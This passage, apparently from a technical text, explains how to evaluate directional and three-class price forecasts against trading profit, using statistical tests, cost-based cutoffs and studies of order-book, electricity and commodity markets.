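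- An econometric model forecast four falls and got two of them right. There are 495 ways to choose four periods out of twelve, and 201 of them include at least two of the actual falls. The probability is 201/495 = 0.41.
- Experts forecast eight falls and got all four actual falls right. There are also 495 ways to choose eight periods, and 70 of them include all four falls. The probability is 70/495 = 0.14.

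Both sets got the direction right in 8 of 12 forecasts. A forecaster who always said "up" would also have been right eight times, and the probability of doing at least that well by luck would have been 1. The best of the seven sets, an average of three forecasts, got nine right, with a probability of 0.07. None of the seven therefore passed at the 5% level, which is unsurprising with only twelve forecasts.

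Investors often see a fund's returns but not the manager's forecasts. For this case Henriksson and Merton proposed a regression of the fund's return on the market's return and a second variable, equal to the market's loss when it falls and zero otherwise (both measured relative to riskless bonds). The coefficient on the second variable estimates (p₁ + p₂ − 1) times the difference between the manager's exposure to the market after an "up" call and after a "down" call. If the manager in the 100-call table held shares worth 100% of the fund after "up" and 20% after "down", the coefficient would be 0.26 × 0.8 = 0.21. Each dollar in the fund would come with free insurance against 21% of any market loss. Because the method doesn't use the forecasts themselves, it relies on an assumption about how the market prices individual shares, and if that assumption is wrong, the estimate of timing skill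 may be wrong too.

### Counting the size of the move

Henriksson and Merton assume that the chance of a correct call doesn't depend on the size of the move. A forecaster who gets small moves right and large ones wrong breaks this assumption, and can pass their test while losing money.

Cumby and Modest (1987), in *Testing for market timing ability*, dropped the assumption. They regress the price change itself on a variable that is 1 after an "up" call and 0 after a "down" call. The slope is the average change after "up" minus the average change after "down", and they test whether it differs from zero. Because this is an ordinary regression, a researcher can add other variables, such as yesterday's price change, to test whether the calls contain any information beyond them.

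Anatolyev and Gerko (2005), in *A trading approach to testing for predictability*, start from a trader who buys one unit after every "up" call and sells one after every "down" call, at no cost. Write d for the position, +1 or −1, and y for the price change. The excess-profitability statistic is

$$EP=\frac{\overline{dy}-\bar d\,\bar y}{\sqrt{4v(1-v)\,s^2/T}},$$

where a bar means an average over the T periods and s² is the variance of y. The first term on top is the trader's average profit. The second is what a trader who bought equally often, but at random times, could expect to earn. In a rising market, both traders gain from the rise itself, and subtracting the second term removes that gain.

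The numerator of the excess-profitability statistic is proportional to Cumby and Modest's slope, so the two tests usually give almost the same answer. The excess-profitability statistic equals √T times the correlation between the calls and the price changes. The Pesaran-Timmermann statistic is almost exactly √T times the correlation between the calls and the *signs* of the price changes.

Suppose that over 100 days a price rises by 6 on ten days, rises by 1 on forty and falls by 2 on fifty, so that its average change is zero. Forecasters D and E each say "up" on 50 days. D correctly predicts 32 of the small rises and 32 of the falls, but misses all ten large rises. E correctly predicts all ten large rises, but only 18 of the small ones and 28 of the falls.

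| | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 64% | 56% |
| Pesaran-Timmermann statistic | 2.81 | 1.21 |
| Average daily profit, free trading | −0.08 | 0.68 |
| Excess-profitability statistic | −0.33 | 2.78 |
| Average directional forecast value | 0.96 | 1.34 |

D has clear skill at direction but loses money, while E's skill shows only in the test that accounts for the size of the moves. Neither test subtracts trading costs, and a cost of 0.68 per trade would eliminate E's significant profit.

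The tests can also disagree when all the moves come from a symmetrical distribution. In the earlier volatility example, a rise had a 60% chance in calm months and a 54% chance in volatile ones. A forecaster who says "up" in calm months and "down" in volatile ones has a hit rate of 53%, compared with the 50% expected from calls made independently of the market's moves. Given enough months, the Pesaran-Timmermann test would detect this skill. The excess-profitability test would not, because a trader who follows these calls earns nothing on average, the same as one who buys half the time at random.

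The last row of the table is the measure that Blaskowitz and Herwartz call directional forecast value. It is the size-weighted direction score counted in gains, so a correct call earns the size of the move and a wrong call earns nothing. In some versions a wrong call loses the size of the move, which doesn't change how forecasters rank. Unlike the other two measures, it doesn't adjust for the base rate, so in a rising market someone who always says "up" will score well. It is better suited to comparing two forecasters on the same days, one of whom can be the person who always says "up". Blaskowitz and Herwartz also show that it is more robust to outlying forecasts than traditional measures are. If the price falls by 1, a forecast of +100 has a squared error of 10,201, but in directional forecast value it misses out on only 1, the same as any other wrong call.

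The right test for a forecaster depends on what the user is paid for. *Categorical Forecasts and Non-Categorical Loss Functions* (2020) proposes another test for users who care about returns but receive only forecasts of direction. It reports that exchange-rate forecasters surveyed by the German ifo Institute did better when the size of the moves was taken into account.

### Buy, sell or do nothing

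A trader with costs has three classes of outcome. The Pesaran-Timmermann test extends to any number of classes by comparing threshold accuracy with the accuracy expected if forecasts and outcomes were independent. Pesaran and Timmermann (1992) applied a three-class version to a survey of demand among French manufacturers.

The extended test treats all wrong classes alike. Eransus and Novales (2014), in *A statistical test for forecast evaluation under a discrete loss function*, illustrate the problem with four classes: large fall, small fall, small rise and large rise. They imagine three models that each make 100 forecasts. The first always gets the sign wrong, the second always gets the sign right but the size wrong, and the third gets everything right. The Pesaran-Timmermann statistic is the same for the first two models because neither predicts the correct class. The standard chi-squared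 test of independence can't tell any of the three apart, because it measures how strongly forecasts and outcomes are related, and forecasts that are always wrong can still be strongly related to outcomes.

Eransus and Novales propose giving each combination of forecast and outcome a penalty, and testing whether the average penalty is lower than forecasts independent of the outcomes would produce. In their example the penalty is 0 for the right class, 1 for the right sign with the wrong size, and 2 or 3 for the wrong sign. Independent forecasts would average 1.5, and the three models average 2.5, 1 and 0. For a trader, the natural penalties would be the average regrets of buying, waiting and selling in each class of outcome. The result depends on the penalties chosen, which Eransus and Novales consider a strength, because otherwise the design of the test would determine them.

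### What distorts the tests

The Pesaran-Timmermann and Henriksson-Merton tests allow for how often the price rises, so a steady trend does not distort their results, but a changing trend can distort them badly. Suppose a price rises on 70% of the first 50 days and 30% of the next 50, and a forecaster says "up" throughout the first half and "down" throughout the second. The hit rate is 70% against an expected 50%, and the Pesaran-Timmermann statistic is 4.0. The standard error treats the 100 calls as separate pieces of evidence, but the forecaster made only one decision, to switch on day 51, and could have made it by luck.

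The general problem is serial correlation, the tendency of each value to resemble the one before. In *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multi-Category Variables* (working paper 2006, published 2009), Pesaran and Timmermann simulated pairs of unrelated series and applied tests that should wrongly find a link 5% of the time. When the correlation between successive values was 0.5, their 1992 test found a link about 9% of the time. When it was 0.8, the rate was about 24%, and using 1,000 observations instead of 50 did not lower it.

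These rates follow from how much independent evidence the data hold. If forecasts and outcomes are unrelated to each other but each is correlated with its own past, T observations are worth only about

$$\frac{T}{1+2\sum_{k\ge1}\rho_x(k)\,\rho_y(k)}$$

independent ones, where the ρ's are the correlations of the calls and of the outcomes' signs with their own values k periods earlier. In the second simulation the denominator is about 2.7, so 1,000 observations carry as much evidence as 370. Each term is a product, so the distortion vanishes if either series has no memory. Daily changes in a heavily traded price have very little, and the simple tests may be adequate for them. A spread between two electricity markets can keep the same sign for many hours, and so can the forecasts of it.

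Pesaran and Timmermann's 1992 test is nearly the same as regressing the outcome's direction on the forecast's direction. Their correction adds the previous period's outcome and forecast to that regression, which brought the false positive rate back to about 5% in all but the smallest samples. The corrected test still finds real links less often when successive values are strongly correlated, because the series then contains less independent evidence. With 500 observations and a weak but real link, it found the link 82% of the time when successive values were uncorrelated and 43% of the time when their correlation was 0.8.

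They then tested professional forecasts of US economic growth from 1992 to 2005, grouped into ranges. In the uncorrected tests, current-year forecasts were clearly informative however the ranges were drawn. After correction, the evidence was robust only with four ranges. Forecasts for the following year showed no reliable skill.

Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2014), in *Testing the value of directional forecasts in the presence of serial correlation*, found the same fault in Fisher's exact test, which Henriksson and Merton use. They propose a bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to estimate how much the statistic varies by luck. The excess-profitability test also assumes independence. *A Simple Out-of-Sample Test of Predictability against the Random Walk Benchmark* offers a version that doesn't. It also leaves out the random trader's profit, which should be zero if the price has no drift.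 If the price drifts upward, though, someone who always predicts "up" can pass this version without any skill at timing.

Overlapping horizons create serial correlation even when daily changes have none. If a forecaster predicts the change over the next five days, every day, consecutive outcomes share four of their five days. If the forecaster just copied the direction of the last five-day move in an unrelated market, a two-sided 5% test would find skill about 19% of the time, by the formula above. One can avoid this by scoring only every fifth forecast, which discards most of the data, or by using standard errors that allow for the overlap. Hourly forecasts for a single day raise a similar problem, because one warm front can make all 24 right or wrong together.

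Trying many models on the same data is perhaps the easiest way to find skill that isn't there. If 20 worthless models are independent, the chance that at least one passes a 5% test is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. Among 100 such models scored over 250 days, the best will typically have a hit rate of about 58%. Dividing the significance level by the number of models is a simple safeguard, so with 20 models each has to pass at 0.25%. This is too strict when the models are variations on one idea. The Superior Predictive Ability test, by the economist Peter Hansen, instead estimates how well the best model would do by luck, allowing for correlation between the models' results. Frömmel and Lampaert (2015), in *Does frequency matter for intraday technical trading*, used it on trading rules for the rouble-dollar exchange rate. Profits were much more common at higher trading frequencies, but trading costs removed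 most of them at every frequency.

The safeguard works only if the researcher counts every model, including those abandoned early. Testing a single model repeatedly also makes false findings of skill more likely. Someone who tests a worthless forecaster at five evenly spaced points as the data accumulate, stopping at the first significant result, will find skill about 14% of the time instead of 5%. *Nonparametric retrospection and monitoring of predictability of financial returns* (Anatolyev, 2009) develops versions of the direction and profitability tests for repeated checks as new data arrive.

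### How many forecasts it takes

Even an honest test of a single model needs a lot of data. To tell a true hit rate p from 50%, with a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of success (the test's power), the number of independent forecasts needed is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2.$$

| True hit rate | Forecasts needed | Years of daily trading |
|---|---|---|
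| 51% | 19,600 | 78 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 20 |
| 53% | 2,200 | 9 |
| 55% | 780 | 3 |
| 60% | 190 | under 1 |

Halving the edge roughly quadruples the data needed. The table applies when rises and falls are equally common, and serial correlation increases the data needed. Few markets stay the same for nine years, so a forecaster with a hit rate of 53% may lose the edge before anyone can prove it existed.

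Using the size of price changes as well as their direction can reduce the number of observations needed to tell skill from luck. If price changes are normally distributed and a good forecast shifts their mean, a hit rate of 53% corresponds to a shift of 0.075 standard deviations. The excess-profitability test would then need about 1,400 observations, compared with 2,200 for a test of direction alone, because the sign of a change is a cruder measure of the shift than the change itself. This fits Anatolyev and Gerko's finding that their excess-profitability test has more power than Pesaran and Timmermann's test of direction. The test of direction can be more reliable in markets with violent spikes, where a few days dominate the variance.

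Tests on investment managers' returns are no quicker at detecting skill. In *Measuring market timing strategies*, simulated managers switch between the S&P 500 share index and US Treasury bills. The most common tests would take longer than a human lifetime to detect skill worth about 2% a year. To show statistically significant skill within four years, a manager would have to beat the index by at least 1% a month. An insignificant result from a few years of data is therefore very weak evidence that a forecaster has no skill.

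### Ranking and the ROC curve

All these tests reduce a forecast to "up" or "down", which discards information when the forecast is a number or a probability. One way to use that information is to turn the forecasts into calls at every possible cutoff and plot, for each cutoff, the share of rises called "up" against the share of falls called "up" (the H and F of the Kuipers score). This gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen rise had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen fall, with ties counting one half. The area is 0.5 for forecasts with no information and 1 for a perfect ranking.

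The area doesn't depend on how common rises are. For a forecaster who gives only "up" or "down", it equals (p₁ + p₂)/2, which is 0.63 for the 100-call table and 0.5 for anyone who always says "up".

The five-day example had three rises and two falls, which make six pairs of one rise and one fall. Forecaster A ranked all six correctly, so the area is 1. B and C each ranked five correctly and have an area of 0.83, although B earned far more when trading was free. The area, like the hit rate, ignores the size of the moves.

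The area also doesn't depend on the level of the forecasts. At a trading cost of 2, tripling A's forecasts would have raised the profit from 0 to 5 without changing their order, so the area would still be 1. A high area with a low profit may therefore mean that the forecasts contain useful information but need rescaling, which is worth checking before discarding a model. The trader can't use the area to choose a cutoff.

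Like squared error, the area combines results from cutoffs that no user would choose. This matters most for rare events. Suppose price spikes occur in 2% of hours, and a forecaster issues a warning before 80% of the spikes and before 10% of the other hours. The area is high, at 0.85, but every 1,000 hours include 16 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so only 14% of the warnings precede a spike. A trader who loses as much on a false warning as they gain on a correct one would do better to ignore them all.

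## Predicting whether a trade will pay

Most of those spike warnings would lead to losing trades. To address this, a forecaster can directly predict whether the spread will fall in the trader's buy, do-nothing or sell class.

### Where to draw the lines

A classifier is a statistical model that learns from labelled past cases how to assign new cases to classes. To label past spreads, the researcher needs a threshold. The natural choice is the trading cost, c, because every case labelled "buy" or "sell" is then a trade-triggering event. The threshold largely determines how common each class is. If the spread is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, the share of cases in each class is as follows.

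| Threshold | Buy | Do nothing | Sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| 2 | 34% | 31% | 34% |
| 5 | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| 10 | 2% | 95% | 2% |

Researchers often set the threshold without looking at costs, because classifiers learn more easily from classes of similar size. *StochLOB* (2026), a model of short-term price trends, uses cryptocurrency labels that put about a third of past moves in the middle class. For the spread above, that means a threshold of 2.15. A trader with a cost of 4 would lose money on many "up" cases, and one with a cost of 1 would find profitable trades in the middle class.

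The same problem arises when a trader chooses the level at which to open a trade. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026), a study of trading the price gap between PepsiCo and Coca-Cola shares, notes that narrower bands capture smaller moves and trigger more trades, so a criterion that ignores trading costs can favour trading too often.

A threshold can also suit one stock but not another. In *Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting*, Briola, Bartolucci and Aste (2024) predicted price moves for 15 NASDAQ stocks from the limit order book, which lists the unfilled offers to buy and sell at each price. They labelled a case "up" or "down" if the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices moved by at least one cent over the next 10, 50 or 100 changes to the book, and "stable" otherwise. In their test data, 94% of Bank of America cases were stable over 10 changes and 68% over 100.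 For Charter Communications, 40% were stable over 10 changes and 9% over 100.

A trader who buys at the sellers' price and later sells at the buyers' price pays the gap between the two. For Bank of America that gap averaged about one cent, so a one-cent rise in the midpoint roughly breaks even before fees. For Charter it averaged between 22 and 35 cents, depending on the year. A forecaster could predict every "up" label for Charter correctly and still lose money on most of the trades.

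### What each mistake costs

A three-class forecast can be wrong in six ways, which fall into three groups. Suppose trading costs 2 and, over 1,000 hours, the spread is +8 in 100 hours, −8 in another 100 and 0 in the remaining 800. A careful forecaster makes the following forecasts.

| | Spread +8 | Spread 0 | Spread −8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Buy" | 60 | 80 | 10 | 150 |
| "Do nothing" | 30 | 640 | 30 | 700 |
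| "Sell" | 10 | 80 | 60 | 150 |
| Total | 100 | 800 | 100 | 1,000 |

Each trade in the right direction earns 8 − 2 = 6. The mistakes cost different amounts:

- A missed trade forgoes a gain of 6.
- A needless trade loses the cost, 2.
- A trade in the wrong direction loses the move and the cost, 8 + 2 = 10. Its regret is twice the move, 16.

The trader makes 120 good trades, 160 needless ones and 20 in the wrong direction, for a profit of 720 − 320 − 200 = 200. With perfect foresight the profit would have been 1,200. The shortfall of 1,000 comes from the 60 missed trades (360), the 160 needless ones (320) and the 20 in the wrong direction (320). Each trade in the wrong direction therefore reduces profit as much as eight needless ones.

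Accuracy counts all these mistakes equally. The careful forecaster is right in 760 of the 1,000 hours, or 76%, but someone who always says "do nothing" is right in 80%. Always saying "do nothing" becomes harder to beat as the events that trigger a trade become rarer. For Bank of America over 10 changes to the book, a forecast that never predicted a move would have been right 94% of the time.

Two other measures, precision and recall, show how well a forecaster finds the rare events. Precision is the share of "buy" calls that are correct, here 60 out of 150, or 40%. Recall is the share of actual buying opportunities that the forecaster called, here 60 out of 100. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.48 here. Researchers often average the F1 scores of the three classes to get the macro-F1, so that the rare classes count as much as the common one. *Multi-Horizon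 Forecasting for Limit Order Books* (2021) lists two models that were both right about 79% of the time but had F1 scores of 44% and 69%.

Precision and recall still don't separate the two kinds of bad trade. Suppose a reckless forecaster also makes 150 "buy" and 150 "sell" calls and gets 60 of each right. Of the 90 wrong "buy" calls, 40 come before a large fall instead of 10, and 40 of the 90 wrong "sell" calls come before a large rise instead of 10. All 700 "do nothing" calls are right.

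| | Never trades | Careful | Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 76% | 82% |
| Precision of trades | none made | 40% | 40% |
| Recall of opportunities | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Profit | 0 | 200 | −280 |

The reckless forecaster has the highest accuracy and macro-F1 but is the only one who loses money. To rank the three correctly, an evaluator has to multiply each cell of the table by its payoff and add the results. A fixed payoff per cell works here because all the large moves are the same size. With real data, a forecaster might catch the small moves and miss the large ones, so the evaluator should use the average payoff of the cases that fell in each cell. The total is then the profit, and the separate cells show which mistakes lose money.

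### How sure a trader has to be

Many classifiers give a probability for each class, and the trader has to decide how high it must be before trading. The cutoff from the cost-loss model applies here too. If q is the probability that a trade will pay, G the average net gain when it does, and L the average net loss when it doesn't, the trader should act when

$$q>\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

If G = 4 and L = 6, the cutoff is 6/10, or 60%. When the probability that the trade pays is 65%, the trader expects to make 0.65 × 4 − 0.35 × 6 = 0.5 per trade. At 55%, the trader expects to lose 0.5 per trade, even though the trade is more likely than not to pay.

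The same formula explains the results of the two forecasters above, who both have a precision of 40%. The careful one's 180 bad trades lose 520 in total, or 2.9 each, so the cutoff is 2.9/(6 + 2.9), about 33%, and 40% is enough. The reckless one's bad trades lose 5.6 each, which raises the cutoff to 48%, so 40% is too low.

When the price is equally likely to move by the same amount m in either direction, a correct trade earns m − c and a wrong one loses m + c. The cutoff then simplifies to

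$$\frac{L}{G+L}=\frac{m+c}{2m}=\frac12+\frac{c}{2m}.$$

The 60% cutoff in the example comes from m = 5 and c = 1. If the moves double to 10 while the cost stays at 1, the cutoff falls to 55%, so a trader can act on weaker evidence when the market is moving more. At a hit rate of p, trading breaks even when the cost is (2p − 1)m. *From orders to prices* (2020) correctly predicted the direction of minute-by-minute returns on the German exchange XETRA in about 70% of cases. If that model is as accurate on large moves as on small ones, its trades can cover a cost of up to 40% of the average move. The paper warns that order costs may prevent a profit.

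The cutoff rule is consistent with the earlier rule that a risk-neutral trader should buy when the mean spread exceeds the cost. If q is the chance that the spread exceeds c, then the expected profit, qG − (1 − q)L, equals the mean spread minus c. The formula splits the mean into a probability, which may be easier to forecast, and two average sizes, which a trader can estimate from past trades. A cutoff based on fixed sizes will be wrong if the sizes vary with the probability. If the trades that look safest also have the largest losses, a trader who uses one L for all trades will set the cutoff too low for those trades.

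The probability also has to be right, and a common way of training classifiers distorts it. To stop a model from predicting "stable" all the time, Briola and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of "up", "stable" and "down" cases. The model's probabilities then assume that the three classes are equally common. Suppose it gives 60% for "up", 30% for "stable" and 10% for "down", while the true shares are 10%, 80% and 10%. Multiplying each probability by its true share gives 0.06, 0.24 and 0.01, and dividing these by their sum gives 19%, 77% and 3%. A trader with a cutoff of 33% would buy at the model's 60% but should stay out at the corrected 19%.

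### Doing nothing when unsure

A trader who needs a 60% chance of a rise to buy and a 60% chance of a fall to sell does nothing when the chance of a rise is between 40% and 60%. Computer scientists call this classification with a reject option. Heiser and colleagues trace it to C. Chow, who in 1970 assigned a fixed penalty to each refusal to answer and showed that the best rule is to refuse when the probability of the most likely class is below a threshold set by that penalty.

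Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and d for refusing to answer. If the most probable class has probability p, answering has an average penalty of 1 − p, so refusing is better when p is below 1 − d. Doing nothing leaves a trader G worse off than a good trade would, and a bad trade leaves them G + L worse off. Dividing both by G + L, so that the penalty for a bad trade is 1, gives d = G/(G + L). The threshold 1 − d is therefore L/(G + L) again.

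Raising the threshold makes the remaining trades more accurate but leaves fewer of them. Suppose G = 4 and L = 6, and a model's 100 forecasts fall into three groups by confidence.

| Confidence | Forecasts | Right | Average profit | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 70% | 1.0 | 10 |
| Medium | 40 | 62% | 0.2 | 8 |
| Low | 50 | 52% | −0.8 | −40 |

Trading on every forecast loses 22. Trading only on the high-confidence group gives the best hit rate, 70%, and earns 10. Trading on the top two groups lowers the hit rate to about 64% but earns 18, the maximum. Profit is highest when the trader adds trades until the next one would only break even, which is usually well after the hit rate has begun to fall.

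Hornek, Potenciano Menci and Pavić (2025), in *Directional Price Forecasting in the Continuous Intraday Market*, tested whether a model's confidence is informative in German electricity trading. From three hours to 35 minutes before each delivery hour, they forecast once a minute whether the average price over the next five minutes would be above or below that of the last four trades. They retrained the models every week on the previous 30 days and tested them from April 2024 to April 2025.

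Using past prices alone, the models were right 51% to 53% of the time. Adding the order book raised the best results to 58.2% between three and two hours before delivery, 55.9% in the next hour and 57.3% in the last half-hour. Adding forecasts of demand and renewable output barely improved accuracy. When Hornek and colleagues kept only the predictions with the highest probabilities, the hit rate and average profit rose.

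Even a trader who knew every direction in advance would have made an average of only €0.24, €0.29 and €0.48 in the three periods, presumably per MWh. If the model was equally good on large and small moves, a trader who followed it and was right 58.2% of the time on moves averaging €0.24 would earn about 0.164 × 0.24 = €0.04 before costs. At a trading cost of €0.10, the trader would need to be right 71% of the time to break even.

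The ranking of the two models depended on whether they were compared by hit rate or by average profit. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, had the better hit rate in two of the three periods. Logistic regression, a simpler model, had a higher average profit among the forecasts with the highest confidence.

A trader could not have earned these profits, because the simulated trades open at the average price of the last four trades, which is no longer on offer. If the offers in the order book have already moved up, the model can correctly predict that the next price will be higher than that average, but the trader would have to buy at the new price. This may account for part of the improvement from the order book. Hornek and colleagues say that the opening price is not tradeable and leave a realistic trading test to later work. Puć and Janczura (2026), in *Scenario generation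 of intraday electricity price paths for optimal trading*, ran trading strategies on transaction data from the same market. Their forecasts of whole price paths beat naive benchmarks under most of the strategies.

### Betting on the Danish price spread

Heiser and colleagues combine these ideas in a model for the wind farm in western Denmark described earlier, where the spread between the day-ahead and balancing prices has a positive median and a negative mean. By default, the farm sells its production forecast in the day-ahead auction, and it bets by selling more than that (overselling) or less (underselling). They make the decision in four steps.

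1. A classifier scores each hour between 0 and 1 according to how strongly the available data, such as weather forecasts and past prices, point to a positive spread.
2. Two thresholds turn the score into a decision. If the score is above the upper one, the farm oversells. If it is below the lower one, the farm undersells. In between, it sells its forecast.
3. A linear formula, with separate weights for overselling and underselling, sets the size of the bet.
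4. After delivery, the prices and the farm's output determine the profit.

They trained the classifier without the hours that had the smallest spreads, because a tiny spread earns almost nothing either way and a small disturbance could flip its sign. They chose the share of hours to leave out, up to 80%, by how well the classifier then ranked hours in a separate month (measured by the area under the ROC curve).

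Leaving out small spreads probably also brings the classifier closer to the mean. In the invented figures used earlier, the spread is +15 in nineteen hours out of twenty and −350 in the twentieth. Negative spreads make up 5% of all hours, but 25% of those left after removing the 80% with the smallest spreads. The expensive hours are therefore overrepresented in the classifier's training data.

Its scores are then no longer true probabilities, so a trader can't compare them with L/(G + L). Heiser and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the thresholds that earned the most on the separate month. Only the order of the scores then matters, because any change that preserves the order would just lead to different thresholds.

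The two thresholds need not be the same distance from one half. In the invented example, overselling gains 15 or loses 350, so it makes money on average only if the chance of a positive spread is above 350/365, or 96%. A 95% chance isn't enough. Underselling gains 350 or loses 15, so the chance of a negative spread only has to be above 4%, and a 5% chance is enough. In the real data, requiring more confidence before overselling consistently reduced the worst losses, and requiring less before underselling tended to reduce them too. Average profit was highest with thresholds of about 0.35 and 0.65.

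Heiser and colleagues tested the model on 22 separate weeks. For each week, they trained it on four months of data and tuned it on a fifth month. The main results are for the wind farm combined with an electrolyser, a machine that uses electricity to make hydrogen. The plant placed a bet in 39% of hours.

| | Share of hours | Profit without bets, per hour | Change from betting |
|---|---|---|---|
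| Bet in the right direction | 19.5% | €183 | +€213 |
| Bet in the wrong direction | 19.6% | €232 | −€133 |
| All hours, including those with no bet | 100% | €223 | +€15 |

The bets were right only about half the time, yet they raised the average profit by about 7%, because a correct bet gained much more on average (G = €213) than a wrong one lost (L = €133). With these values, the cutoff is 133/346, or 38%, so bets that are right half the time make money. The bets were right in 19.5% of all hours and wrong in 19.6%, so they added 0.195 × 213 − 0.196 × 133, or about €15 an hour.

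The change in profit from a bet is the amount oversold or undersold multiplied by the spread. Correct bets must therefore have been larger than wrong ones, or have fallen in hours with larger spreads, or both. The heavy tail of negative spreads would produce this pattern if many of the bets were on underselling, which often loses a little and occasionally gains a lot. The electrolyser also allows larger underselling bets, because the plant can buy up to 3.6 MWh an hour in the auction instead of selling.

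With the bets, the average profit in the worst 5% of hours was 19% lower than without them. Always betting the maximum in the predicted direction earned about 3% more on average than using the size formula, but the formula's result in the worst 5% of hours was 86% better.

Results also varied widely from week to week. The biggest gains mostly came in weeks when conditions resembled the training data, and in the least similar weeks the bets earned nothing or lost money. In one week, the Danish farm without an electrolyser lost about as much on its bets as it would have earned without betting. The test covered only 22 weeks, and a few price peaks can decide the result, so a gain of 7% could be partly luck. Heiser and colleagues suggest also not betting in hours that look unlike anything in the training data, however confident the classifier is.

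The main results assume that the plant runs its electrolyser with perfect knowledge of balancing prices. When Heiser and colleagues instead used the previous hour's price as the forecast, profit fell from €238 to €216 an hour, less than the wind farm earned without an electrolyser. Perfect knowledge doesn't explain the gain from betting, though, because the best way to run the electrolyser depends on the balancing and hydrogen prices but not on the bids. A worse price forecast therefore reduces profit by the same amount with or without bets.

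The method raised average profit by 7%, but would have raised it by 88% with the true direction for every hour. Heiser and colleagues attribute about 65% of the gap between their model and perfect foresight to mistakes in direction, and the rest to the size of the bets.

### Counting complete transactions

All the measures so far score each forecast separately, but a trader who opens a position also has to close it. Briola and colleagues therefore read a series of forecasts as a series of trades. The trader sells at the first "down", holds through any "stable" forecasts, and at the first "up" closes the position and buys. Applying the same rule to the actual labels gives the transactions that the trader should have made. Their measure is

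$$p_T=\frac{C}{A+F-C},$$

where A is the number of transactions in the actual labels, F the number in the forecasts and C the number that match. They call it the probability of executing a correct transaction, although it is really a measure of overlap, equal to 1 only if the two sets of transactions are the same.

Two invented series of 13 forecasts illustrate this. In the first, the forecasts match the label 9 times and the F1 score is 0.64, but they miss the whole first rise. The trader sells once and holds the position through that rise, so none of the three correct transactions takes place and p_T is 0. In the second, only 4 forecasts match and the F1 score is 0.29. But each run of "up" or "down" labels contains at least one correct forecast, so the trader makes all three transactions, though mostly late, and p_T is 1.

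On the NASDAQ shares, p_T never exceeded 0.19 over any horizon. The kind of mistake mattered as well as the number, because predicting "down" before a rise opens or closes a position at the wrong time, while predicting "stable" often leaves the position as it was. Over 100 changes to the order book, the model predicted "down" for 43% of actual rises in shares with a wide gap between buying and selling prices, and for 15% in shares with a gap of about one cent.

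For Pfizer over 50 changes, acting only on forecasts with a probability of at least 90% raised the correlation between forecast and actual classes from 0.38 to 0.74 but lowered p_T from 0.15 to 0. Briola and colleagues explain that filtering out the other forecasts breaks up the sequence of signals, so the trader misses the signal to close a position. This is a problem for traders who rely on the next forecast to close each trade, but they could instead close after a fixed time.

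p_T also falls because skipped transactions count against the forecaster, even if they would have lost money after costs. Suppose the labels contain 100 transactions, of which 20 earn 3 each after costs and 80 lose 1 each. A trader who makes only the 20 profitable ones earns 60 and has a p_T of 0.2, while one who makes all 100 loses 20 and has a p_T of 1. Briola and colleagues designed the measure to avoid the unrealistic assumptions of simulated trading, such as free trades that are always executed, but it does so by leaving out prices and costs altogether. A high p_T means the trader entered and left the market at roughly the right times, but the trades may still have lost money.

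More recent work on order books has not settled on a measure. *Event History Over Scale* (2026), which covers both shares and electricity, adjusts the threshold for each horizon but still ranks models by macro-F1, the measure that put the reckless forecaster first. *Probabilistic Limit Order Book Forecasting with Conditional Diffusion Models* (2026) adds a decision-based test in which a trader has to sell a fixed amount of bitcoin, either at once or by offering it at a higher price and waiting. If nobody accepts within 20 updates of the book, the trader has to take whatever buyers are then offering. This test measures the cost of a bad forecast in money, but it has to assume when an offer would be accepted. The simulation counts the sale as made once the midpoint reaches the offered price or the queue of orders at that price has shrunk enough, although a real seller might still be waiting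 behind others.

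## What happened when error measures were compared with profit

To find out how closely forecast error is related to profit in real markets, researchers usually apply a trading rule to a set of forecasts and compare each forecast's error with the profit from following it. The result depends on the trading rule as well as on the forecasts.

### Interest rates, hogs and currencies

Leitch and Tanner asked why profit-seeking firms pay for professional forecasts when a naive model often has about the same RMSE or MAE. They suggested that these measures may have little to do with how much profit a forecast produces, and tested this on forecasts of US Treasury bill rates. Dorfman and McIntosh (1997) summarise the results in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*. The correlation between RMSE and profit was not significant and often had the wrong sign, with larger errors going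 with higher profits, but the hit rate was significantly correlated with profit.

Leitch and Tanner (1995), in *Professional economic forecasts*, then used the hit rate to judge forecasts of GNP, a measure of a country's total output. Earlier evaluations based on errors had found professional forecasts little better than assuming no change, but on the hit rate the professionals clearly beat the cheaper alternatives. Nobody trades GNP, so the comparison relies on the link between direction and profit that they had found for interest rates. A firm that uses a GNP forecast to plan production may also care a great deal about the size of the change.

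Part of the link between hit rate and profit comes from the trading rule. If a trader buys one unit whenever the forecast is for a rise and sells one whenever it is for a fall, profit depends on getting the direction right, and the size of the forecast error never affects a trade. Any study that uses this rule therefore favors the hit rate over measures of error size.

Dorfman and McIntosh calculated how much money a given hit rate earns after trading costs. Using daily futures prices for corn and soybeans, they created forecasts that were right on a chosen share of days, picked at random, and simulated each year of trading 5,000 times. The trader always held one contract, bought or sold according to the forecast, and paid $50 for each complete trade. For 1988, a trader with almost no dislike of risk would have made the following amounts.

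| Hit rate | Corn | Soybeans |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$6,200 | −$6,300 |
| 55% | −$1,700 | $6,400 |
| 60% | $2,500 | $18,800 |
| 100% | $37,000 | $120,400 |

A trader who tosses a coin changes position on about half of the 250 trading days. At $50 each, 125 trades cost $6,250, almost exactly the loss in the first row. The break-even hit rate was about 57% for corn but 52.5% for soybeans, because the average soybean move was worth roughly three times as much. A 55% hit rate therefore made money in soybeans and lost money in corn. The correct calls fell on random days, so these figures don't account for the possibility that a real forecaster is right mostly on small moves.

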